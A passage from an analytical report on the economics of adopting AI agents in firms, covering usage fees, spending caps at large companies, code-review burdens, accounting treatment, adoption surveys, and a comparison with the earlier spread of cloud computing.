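| Security | Usually small, unless the robot is on a network | Up-front work, sunk, then recurring monitoring, avoidable |
| People who look after it | Operators and technicians: recurring, avoidable | Review labour: recurring, avoidable |
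| Mistakes and breakdowns | Repairs, scrap and lost output: recurring, sunk | Wrong payments, lost records and corrections: recurring, sunk |
| Later changes | New engineering when the product changes: occasional, sunk | Rework when the model changes: occasional, sunk |

Unlike a robot arm, an AI agent leaves the firm with no hardware to buy at the start or resell if it abandons the project. The firm loses only the set-up work that its next system can't reuse.

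There seems to be no public breakdown of set-up costs for agents as detailed as the one for welding robots. Agents aren't yet good at installing themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, cites SaaSBench, a benchmark on which agents still have difficulty configuring and connecting business systems with many components. If they improve, the $20,000 cost of connecting the invoice agent would shrink, but a manager would still have to spend time deciding what the agent may pay, and to whom.

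Security rules also add a little to the usage fee. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists a 10% surcharge for processing data only in the United States. Anthropic also keeps data from these models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. It exempts some eligible customers for now, so a firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will store their data must check whether it qualifies before it connects anything.

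### What the usage fee depends on

Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. Text that the model reads costs less than text that it writes, and text that it has recently read costs less again, because the supplier keeps a processed copy in a cache. OpenAI gives its customers this formula, with each rate per million tokens:

charge = (input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000

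Agents use a lot of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed, because at each step the model receives the instructions and the record of everything done so far. A long task might involve 100,000 tokens of new input, a million tokens of cached input, and 20,000 tokens of output.

| Model | Input rate | Cached rate | Output rate | Charge for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $3.00 |
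| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |

The OpenAI rates are from September 2026, and the charges leave out fees for storing text in the cache. Without caching, the task would cost $9.60 on Claude Fable 5.2 instead of $1.80. OpenAI charges twice the standard rate for its fast mode and adds $10 for every thousand web searches an agent makes.

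No two models need exactly the same number of tokens for a task, although the table assumes they do. A model that makes a mistake and starts again can cost more than one that has a higher rate but gets the task right the first time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a review by a firm that tests AI models, found that Claude Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. Without a promotional price, it would also have cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher. OpenAI advertises that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. This is a seller's claim, but it is relevant because a firm is paying to get tasks finished.

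The measured cost per task varies widely, even for one model. Developers can usually set how much effort a model puts into a problem, and more effort uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports $10.85 per task for that model on a broad set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* reports $2.37 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $1.10 for Claude Opus 5, both at the low effort setting. The two pages give Claude Fable 5.1 different top scores, so they probably use different versions of the tests, and the gap between its two costs is only a rough guide to the effect of effort. Office work can cost more. On a test that includes analysing spreadsheets built from thousands of files, The Decoder reports $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 at full effort, compared with $22.30 for Claude Fable 5.

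To cost $1 a query, the hypothetical invoice agent would therefore need short tasks or a modest model. At $17.79 a query, its fees would be $356,000 a year, over three times what the clerks cost.

Rates have been falling, which should help. If the invoice agent's fee dropped by 90%, its saving would rise to $58,000 a year and its net present value to $72,000, though the $40,000 for review would stay the same. But firms' total bills have risen because they use so many more tokens. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an index in which the price of a token fell by more than 90% from 2023 while spending on language models doubled in well under a year. She also cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved during 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, which together make the bill 2.75 times as large.

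If each extra task saves a firm $5 and costs $3, the firm should want more of them, even though its bill will grow. But it has to know what the tasks cost and save, and in 2026 many firms found that they didn't.

### Budgets that ran out

Uber, the best-documented case, encouraged employees to use AI coding tools as much as possible, ranked engineers by their usage on leaderboards, and spent its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. By June it had set a limit, which a company spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) put at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool. An employee with two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month.

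In August Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that costs had fallen even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. He credited better caching, a different default model and letting engineers see what they were spending, and said the savings had not come from restricting access. The caps were already in place by then, so it's hard to know how much of the drop came from the engineering. Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, had said in May that it was "very hard to draw a line" from usage statistics to more useful features for customers.

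Other large companies have done much the same. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report with unnamed sources, reports that Apple cut the daily limit for some engineers to $200 in October and plans a $25 daily limit for some teams. Over 21 working days, that is $4,200 and $525 a month. Employees who need more would have to ask senior leaders. Microsoft reportedly cut its internal spending on Anthropic's Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta and Walmart as other firms with limits.

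Accenture denied widely repeated news reports that it had set a firm limit of $29 per employee per month on Claude, and told Forbes that the figure illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). According to Waterschoot's account of the leaked memo, the company pays a basic amount centrally and charges anything above it to a project's budget, with approval. This is ordinary cost control, and arguably better than a flat cap, because the manager who approves the spending can see what the project gets for it.

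The firms that use AI most heavily spend about $7,500 per employee per month, according to the Ramp AI Index, cited in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Ramp sells corporate cards and expense-control software, so it profits when companies worry about these bills. The figure covers only the heaviest users, so it doesn't show what an ordinary firm spends.

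Most of these caps apply to tools that employees use at will, above all for programming. They are less relevant to an agent like the one for invoices, which has a fixed job and a fairly predictable number of tasks. An engineer who reaches the cap on the 20th of the month has to stop, even if the next task would have saved the firm ten times its cost. A fixed capital budget can likewise prevent a firm from buying a robot that would have saved more than it cost.

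In November 2026, Bain surveyed 150 finance chiefs and senior finance leaders at North American and European companies with revenue above $1 billion. Bain advises finance executives, so it has something to gain from the finding that they lack control. Randall (2026), in *Agentic AI is spending your clients' money*, reports that 77% had already incurred unexpected costs from agents. Among companies piloting or using agents, only 10% captured nearly all the related spending in their formal cost reports, and 16% could forecast the next quarter's costs to within 10%. Just 30% of respondents had fully established spending limits for agents.

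In the survey, 61% of the companies with agents said returns had met or exceeded expectations, while 23% reported a shortfall. It's hard to know how reliable those answers are when so few of the companies record nearly all of the costs. Among companies that tracked costs and results for at least some uses, 75% were satisfied, compared with 45% of those that didn't. Bain recommends tracking, and it may well help, but firms may also be more inclined to measure the projects that are going well.

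The forecasting result matters most for investment decisions, because a 10% error in a three-year project's savings matters about as much as the choice between a 9% and a 15% discount rate. If most large firms can't forecast an agent's costs to within 10% for three months, a three-year forecast should have a wide range around it.

### Who checks the work?

An agent's fees appear on an invoice, but the labour of reviewing its work is harder to see because the reviewers are already on the payroll. The best records of this labour come from programming, where software logs who proposed each change and who reviewed it.

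He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

It reached the target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical change got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, which they got by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers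 chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew gradually with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The company was enthusiastic about AI and placed no limits on spending on it, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. A bank with 30-year-old systems and a monthly cap on AI spending should expect a smaller gain.

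Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request. If AI caused the whole doubling in pull requests, each additional one cost about $37 in fees. Under the more cautious estimate of AI's effect, each cost about $61. Either amount is roughly what a firm pays for an hour of a programmer's time, so the fees alone could easily be worth paying.

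But somebody had to review the extra code. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because volume also grew, the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19% to 84%.

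So the company kept its review costs down partly by having people review less. That may have been sensible, since neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor other rough signs of trouble rose. But these measures miss outages, faults that take longer to surface, and code that has become harder to maintain. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist supervising a coding agent who spotted a physically invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. A reviewer without that training, or an automated one that relied on the tests, could have approved it.

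AI tools may increase the code developers write much more than the software they finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the versions that go out to users.

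Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simple version of their model, with two inputs of equal weight, output relative to its starting level is

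Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code that AI supplies and H is human effort on the later stages, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, Y rises by only 26%. To get much more out, the firm has to expand or automate the later stages too.

The estimates are less clear-cut than the formula, and they cover GitHub activity and public app stores, not the software most firms write for their own use. The number of new apps rose in most of the stores Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people just hadn't found them.

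The two studies are compatible. Among the GitHub developers, pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, a little more than at He and colleagues' company, and most of the shrinkage happened after the pull request stage. A finance department will overstate the saving if it values an agent by the number of changes it produces instead of by what the firm sells or no longer has to pay for.

### How much checking is worth paying for?

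A firm can also save on review by checking only some of an agent's work. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, L the loss if the error gets through, d the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

For the invoice agent, c is $2. If wrong payments cost the firm $500 each on average and the clerk catches 80% of them, checking every query pays only if more than one query in 200 goes wrong. That threshold falls to one in 2,000 when the possible loss is $5,000 and rises to one in 20 when it is $50.

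The firm could therefore let small payments through and check large ones. In Bain's survey, 87% of companies that had deployed agents already required a human to review consequential actions or those above a set limit. If 60% of the invoice queries involve sums small enough to go unchecked, review costs $16,000 a year instead of $40,000, and the project's net present value at 15% rises from $31,000 to $86,000, less the cost of any errors that get through. If one in 100 of the 12,000 unchecked queries led to a $50 loss that the clerk would have prevented, those errors would cost $6,000 a year, well below the $24,000 saved on review.

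This calculation counts only losses that fall on the firm. It also requires an estimate of p, which the firm gets by having people check the work. A firm that stops checking won't notice if a new model makes more mistakes than the old one, so it makes sense to keep reviewing a random sample even of small payments.

### When the supplier changes the model

A factory owner decides when to change its robots, but a supplier can change an agent's model on its own schedule. OpenAI, for example, is winding down the service that let customers train their own versions of its models, and existing versions will work only until it retires the models they are based on. A customer can't recover the money it spent on that training, and it doesn't control how long it can use the result.

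Suppliers usually keep old models available for a while after a new release, so firms don't have to switch at once. A firm may still want to switch for a lower price. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than Claude Fable 5.1, which came out only in September 2026. But the firm should repeat its tests before it switches. If the invoice agent needed another $15,000 of testing at the end of its first and second years, its net present value at a 15% discount rate would fall from $31,000 to $7,000. A firm that automates its tests during set-up would pay less each time.

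A firm can also lose access to the model its agent runs on. Anthropic's announcements include one about a disruption during which customers could not use Claude Fable 5 at all. The invoice clerks could take over for a few days if the firm still employs enough of them. The firm could also arrange a second supplier, but it would have to test that supplier's model as well.

### How the costs appear in the accounts

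A robot counts as equipment, so the firm records its price and the cost of installation and testing as an asset, then spreads the total over the machine's expected life. Usage fees for an agent are operating expenses, so the firm deducts them from profit straight away.

Custom integration falls between the two, and its accounting treatment depends on where the firm reports. Under US rules, a firm that uses software on a supplier's computers can generally record the cost of configuring, coding and testing as an asset and spread it over the expected length of the contract. It must record the cost of training and most data cleaning as an expense immediately. International standards, which apply in Europe and many other places, are stricter. The committee that interprets them concluded in 2021 that a customer usually doesn't control the supplier's software and so has no asset to record. Code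 that the customer owns and controls can still qualify.

Suppose that under US rules $45,000 of the invoice agent's $60,000 set-up cost qualifies as an asset, and the remaining $15,000, for data cleaning, does not. The firm then deducts the $15,000 in the first year and spreads the $45,000 evenly over three years.

| Effect on profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 recorded as an asset | $10,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
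| All set-up costs deducted at once | −$20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The cash flows are identical, so the net present value is too, apart from any effect on tax. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may see the two cases differently. If the firm has to deduct the agent's full cost at once, the agent lowers first-year profit by $20,000. A robot with the same cash flows would raise it by $20,000, because the firm could spread the robot's cost over three years. This gives the manager a reason to prefer an agent that needs little custom work, even if a tailored one would save the firm more.

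## How far have firms got in deploying agents?

In early autumn 2026, about a quarter of US businesses were using AI. It's much harder to say how many were using agents, because the main official surveys ask about AI in general. Most figures on agents come from consultancies that poll large companies, and the figure in one of these polls fell by 16 points in one quarter and rose by 28 in the next.

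### How many firms use any AI?

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million US businesses and asks each one every 12 weeks whether it has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to a chart of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. These figures count any use of AI, from drafting one advert with a chatbot to running a thousand agents, so they don't show how many businesses have deployed agents.

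Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes in a comparison of US surveys. Under that wording, the share of firms using AI was 10% in October 2025. If the two series are joined, AI use appears to jump by about 70% within weeks, but most of that increase is probably due to the new question.

Businesses have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In 2023, they had expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by only 14%.

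In the European Union, 20.0% of firms with ten or more people outside the financial sector used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In the UK, 35% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) by the ONS, the national statistics office. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, also use data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They find that AI use is growing, but keep the OECD and Eurostat figures separate because the populations and definitions differ.

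Payment data and surveys of executives produce much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in Ramp's payment data bought an AI product or service in September. That share covers only businesses in Ramp's data, although the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

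| Businesses covered | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | September to October 2026 | 24.6% |
| EU enterprises with ten or more people | Use of AI technology | 2025 | 20.0% |
| UK firms with ten or more employees | Use of at least one listed AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| US firms in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
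| Firms of executives in four countries | Active use, as reported by an executive | Published early 2026 | 69% |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting firms in one survey and workers in another. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau put adoption at about 18% of firms, while a survey by the Atlanta Fed implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms adopt more and employ more people, so the second figure should be higher. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment and finds that the share rises only to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.

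The rest probably depends on who answers and what they count as use. According to TechInformed's summary, the Federal Reserve's list of reasons includes differences in what respondents know and a wish to give the answer that sounds good. A chief executive may know about an AI project that the person filling in the Census form has never heard of, or count a trial that that person would leave out.

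Firms that use AI often use it in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10% of the firms they surveyed responded, so the exact shares are uncertain. In the UK, only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees said they used it extensively.

### How deeply do large companies use it?

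Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied about 500 of the largest listed US companies through their annual reports to the securities regulator. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI by keyword, then used a language model to score each company from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). They checked the scores by hand.

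In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Together, the two groups made up only 5% in 2022. Technology companies were about two thirds of those that scored 5, which leaves roughly 4% of the other companies with that score. Among banks, none scored 5 and 85% scored 3, meaning they used AI in particular products or processes without much emphasis on financial results.

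These scores cover AI of every kind, so the 11% isn't an estimate of how many companies depend on agents. Yu and colleagues' example of a 5, from Meta, includes systems that rank posts and help advertisers reach customers. Their example of a 4, from FedEx, includes tests of driverless vehicles and parcel-sorting robots. A company can also use agents heavily without describing them in its annual report.

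*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, to workers' job titles and public companies' financial accounts. The study is by OpenAI employees and two academics whom the company paid. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, so these customers accounted for about half of the growth.

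Little of that growth came from agents. ChatGPT and similar tools that answer requests generated the overwhelming majority of the text, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generated little. A company could therefore have quadrupled its use of AI without delegating much work to agents. The data end in March 2026 and exclude other suppliers. They also exclude software that customers build on OpenAI's models, where many custom agents would appear.

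### How many firms use agents?

In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Coding agents were the most clearly established kind, with 31% of the larger organisations scaling them.

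The accounting and consulting firm KPMG polls US companies with revenue above $1 billion every quarter. Its results have been much less steady.

| KPMG survey | Share deploying agents |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 11% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 33% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 26% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Latest round, reported in October 2026 | 62% |

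The figures up to the third quarter of 2025 appear in a CIO Dive news brief and in KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). The latest figure comes from a trade news report, Blake's *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (2026), and is less certain than the others.

KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) says the drop from 42% to 26% doesn't match what the firm sees among leading clients, and suggests that executives had adopted a stricter definition of an agent. That is plausible, since a chatbot that looks up an order could have counted as an agent in September but not in December. But if this were the main cause, it would be odd for the share to more than double the following quarter.

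A change in who answered, or in how KPMG asked, seems at least as likely. Chance alone is a poor explanation because, with 130 randomly chosen respondents in each round, a change of more than about 11 points would be unusual. Other answers changed even more in the same quarter. The share of executives who agreed that new AI-based companies were taking market share rose from 14% to 76%, and the share whose companies had changed their approach to entry-level hiring rose from 18% to 64%. Large companies don't change that much in three months. KPMG also reports 130 respondents, but some of the tables published with the results add up to 305.

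The drop is therefore weak evidence that firms were switching agents off. The rise since early 2025 is more believable, because McKinsey also found an increase among large companies. But the level could easily be ten points too high or too low. Deployment also varies between industries. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), only 19% of asset managers and private equity firms were deploying agents, while 52% were running pilots. Among companies in all industries, 18% were coordinating several agents across their workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier.

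### Agents that act without approval

A firm that deploys an agent may still approve everything the agent does. According to KPMG's *The ROI Horizon* (2026), 63% of organisations required a person to validate agents' output in early 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. In late 2025, 60% barred agents from accessing sensitive data without human oversight. In Bain's later survey of finance chiefs, an even higher share required review of consequential actions.

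None of these surveys counts agents that act without approval of each step. A clerk who checks a finished batch of invoices is validating output, but the agent may have taken dozens of unsupervised steps to produce it. We also cannot assume that the 37% of organisations without a validation requirement have autonomous agents, because some may use agents only to draft text that an employee would edit anyway.

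The increase from 22% to 63% could mean that companies have become more cautious, or that they have begun giving agents tasks worth checking. A company whose agent summarised meetings in 2025 and schedules payments in 2026 would have good reason to add a check, even if it trusted the agent more than before.

### Small firms are closer behind than they were with robots

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but the gap is much narrower than it is for robots. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's October 2026 data, which show that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more workers used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. In the UK, the figures were 49% for firms with at least 250 employees and 28% for those with fewer than ten. In both countries, the larger firms were about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as the smaller ones.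 In Canada, enterprises with more than 250 employees were nearly six times as likely to use robots as those with 10 to 99.

The difference is even larger in how intensively firms use the technology. Robots per worker rise with plant size, but Chatterji and colleagues found that larger public companies used ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee, though they were more likely to buy it. In the UK, 17% of AI users with fewer than ten employees described their use as extensive, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates suggests that about 5% of the smallest firms and 4% of the largest use AI extensively. Large firms were more often unsure of the answer, so it is best to treat the two figures as equal.

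One would expect this of a product sold by individual subscription, since a small office can pay for just one employee's chatbot, whereas a small plant has to buy a whole robot cell.

Agents may turn out to be more like robots in this respect. In McKinsey's survey, the gap between larger and smaller organisations grew from about five percentage points to 18 in a year. Largely fixed integration costs could explain this, as they may for robots. But McKinsey's smaller group includes any organisation with revenue of up to $1 billion, so its results are weak evidence about a firm with 20 employees.

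### Money is rarely the main obstacle

Firms that don't use AI cite a lack of expertise more often than cost as the reason. Among EU companies with 50 to 249 employees, 10.51% cited a lack of expertise and 5.67% cited costs, according to Euronews (2026). These shares are small apparently because they are percentages of all companies, including those that already use AI and those that have never considered it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of Eurostat data, reports that only 11.1% of EU enterprises had considered AI without using it. About 70% of that group lacked the expertise.

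The order is similar elsewhere. Euro-area firms that used little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, according to a paper covered in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). In the UK, around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees said a lack of expertise had delayed them, while cost had delayed between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size. Among UK firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no obstacles.

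Many firms see no use for AI, and the same is true of robots. The Independent Tribune reports that about 63% of North Carolina businesses that didn't plan to use AI within six months said it wasn't applicable to them. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the most common reasons for not adopting AI were a lack of identified need and limited skills.

Those surveys cover AI in general. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026) has the best list for large companies that are considering agents.

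| Obstacle named by executives, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 80% |
| Data privacy | 77% |
| Data quality | 65% |
| Complexity of agent systems | 65% |
| Lack of organisational infrastructure | 41% |
| Unclear AI strategy | 32% |
| Budget constraints | 26% |

Reliability was also a common concern. In the same survey, 69% of executives named it as one of their main requirements for deploying agents, and in the previous round more than three in five said they kept people involved because they didn't trust the agents enough. By mid-2026, the most common concern among banks was the readiness of their data (63%), followed by the complexity of agent systems (49%) and a shortage of people able to oversee agents (41%).

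KPMG sells advice on security, data and governance, and it polls companies that can afford to spend over $100 million a year on AI, so its list probably understates money as an obstacle for ordinary firms. The share of companies citing budget constraints had also risen from 8% two quarters earlier, though the same survey round contained several other implausible jumps. But in official European surveys, which KPMG had no part in, firms also cite lack of expertise more often than cost.

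These answers are better evidence that firms aren't short of cash than that cost is unimportant, because a firm that lacks expertise or sees no need for an agent may have concluded that the project wouldn't pay.

### Do losses come before gains?

Even a firm that overcomes these obstacles may do worse at first. McElheran and co-authors (2025) found that adopting AI lowered productivity at US manufacturing plants before raising it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Yu and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute such dips to new technology that doesn't yet fit a firm's management practices. The plant data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly prediction and image recognition, not agents.

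Yu and colleagues also found a J-curve in profits. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% for those with a score of 1, 12.4% for those with a 3, and 17.4% for those with a 5. This is weaker evidence because it compares different companies instead of following each one over time. Companies with a 5 include Microsoft and Google's parent, which were very profitable before they adopted much of today's AI. The researchers found no clear relationship between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

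The dip resembles the slow start with robots and has much the same explanation. But the robot studies mainly show delayed gains, whereas McElheran and co-authors found a loss. It's also unclear whether the gains from agents would take as long. A firm can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon, but retraining the clerks who check its work takes as long as with any other technology.

A dip of the same length would do more damage to an agent project than to a robot project. Suppose the invented robot cell and the invented invoice agent each save nothing in their first year and then perform as planned, with no extra years at the end. At a 15% discount rate, the cell's net present value falls from $104,000 to $26,000, so it is still worth building. The agent's falls from $31,000 to about −$4,000, because it has only two good years left to recover its cost, compared with the cell's seven.

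### How much work do agents do?

Adoption surveys can't show how far firms have got, because they count every firm that deploys an agent equally, however much work the agent does. Suppose two manufacturers each install the invoice agent, and one sends it 200 queries a year while the other sends it all 20,000 of its queries. Both count as firms that deploy agents, though the second firm's agent does a hundred times as much work.

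Indirect evidence suggests that AI of all kinds had taken over little work by early 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of US firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI had reduced employment at just 2% of firms. An agent that answered every invoice query without help would most likely be counted as replacing a task, but so would much older kinds of automation.

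Suppliers' records are more detailed, but they measure activity rather than finished work. It's also hard to tell from a chat what job the user was doing. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own survey of workers with studies of chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each of the four sources measured which tasks people use AI for, and no two measures had a correlation above 0.4. This seems to be largely because the software that classifies the chats usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it assigns too many chats to a few generic tasks.

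A better measure would count the tasks that agents complete and staff accept without redoing, and record the time spent on review. Many firms could collect this from their own system logs. The ONS says it is exploring ways to measure how firms build agents into their processes, and aims to settle its priorities for AI statistics by March 2027.

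## How can agents spread without passing through the capital budget?

A capital budget can slow only the purchases that go through it. A firm can also pay for an agent from its operating budget, software it already uses may come with an agent switched on, or employees may start using one without asking. Something similar happened twenty years ago, when firms could start renting servers instead of buying them.

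### When servers became a monthly fee

Amazon launched its cloud service in 2006, which let firms rent computing power instead of buying it. *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* (DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 30% of firms in OECD countries used the cloud by 2016. Robots took almost three times as long to reach a similar share of Danish manufacturers. The two groups of firms are too different for an exact comparison, but the cloud probably spread faster. Although firms no longer needed to buy a server first, 70% still weren't using the cloud after a decade.

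Large, old companies are usually the first to adopt a new technology, but SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that the cloud appealed to small, young ones, probably because it has no fixed overhead costs.

*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) compares spending on outsourced IT, which includes the cloud, with investment in IT that plants owned, across more than 26,000 US manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Outsourcing helped productivity most in a plant's first five years, and it made young plants more likely to survive. Owned IT also made young plants more productive if they survived, but it made survival less likely. The gains from outsourcing appeared only after 2009, around the time cloud services became good enough for business use. That timing suggests the cloud was responsible, though the data don't separate it from other outsourced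 IT.

Jin and McElheran found that new plants benefited from renting mainly because of uncertainty, not small size or a shortage of money. Managers of a new plant don't know whether its product will sell, and they can stop renting if it fails. Renting therefore gives them much of the value of waiting without the delay. New plants owned by established companies also benefited, but only in industries that were new to the parent. A large company trying an unfamiliar line of work may have as much reason to rent an agent as a start-up does.

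### A tax break for buying slowed renting

In 2008 the UK introduced an allowance that let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit in the year they bought it, up to a ceiling. The government later changed the ceiling several times, within a range of £25,000 to £1 million. The allowance covered servers but not cloud fees.

DeStefano and colleagues compared firms that could buy extra equipment more cheaply because of these changes with firms that couldn't. They grouped firms by their investment before the government announced the policy, so firms couldn't choose their group. The first group's capital investment rose by an estimated 61.7% between 2007 and 2013, but its cloud adoption was 17 percentage points lower (the average adoption rate was 28%). Small and medium-sized firms reacted most strongly. DeStefano and colleagues calculate that the allowance delayed the spread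 of the cloud in the UK by more than a year, and that without the allowance 30% more firms would have used AI, though from a very low base.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Suppose a firm pays tax at 25% and buys a $100,000 machine. Deducting the full price at once saves $25,000 in tax now. Spreading the deduction over ten years saves $2,500 a year, which is worth about $16,000 today at a 9% discount rate. The allowance therefore amounts to a price cut of about 9%, which seems small for a 17-point drop in cloud adoption. Firms can also normally deduct cloud fees as they pay them, so the allowance arguably removed a tax disadvantage of buying rather than creating an advantage.

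A similar tax break today would favour robots and a firm's own servers over rented agents. It would probably have less effect on agents than on the cloud, because a firm could buy a server that did much the same job as a rented one, but few firms could buy and run their own equivalent of the best rented models.

### Paying from the operating budget

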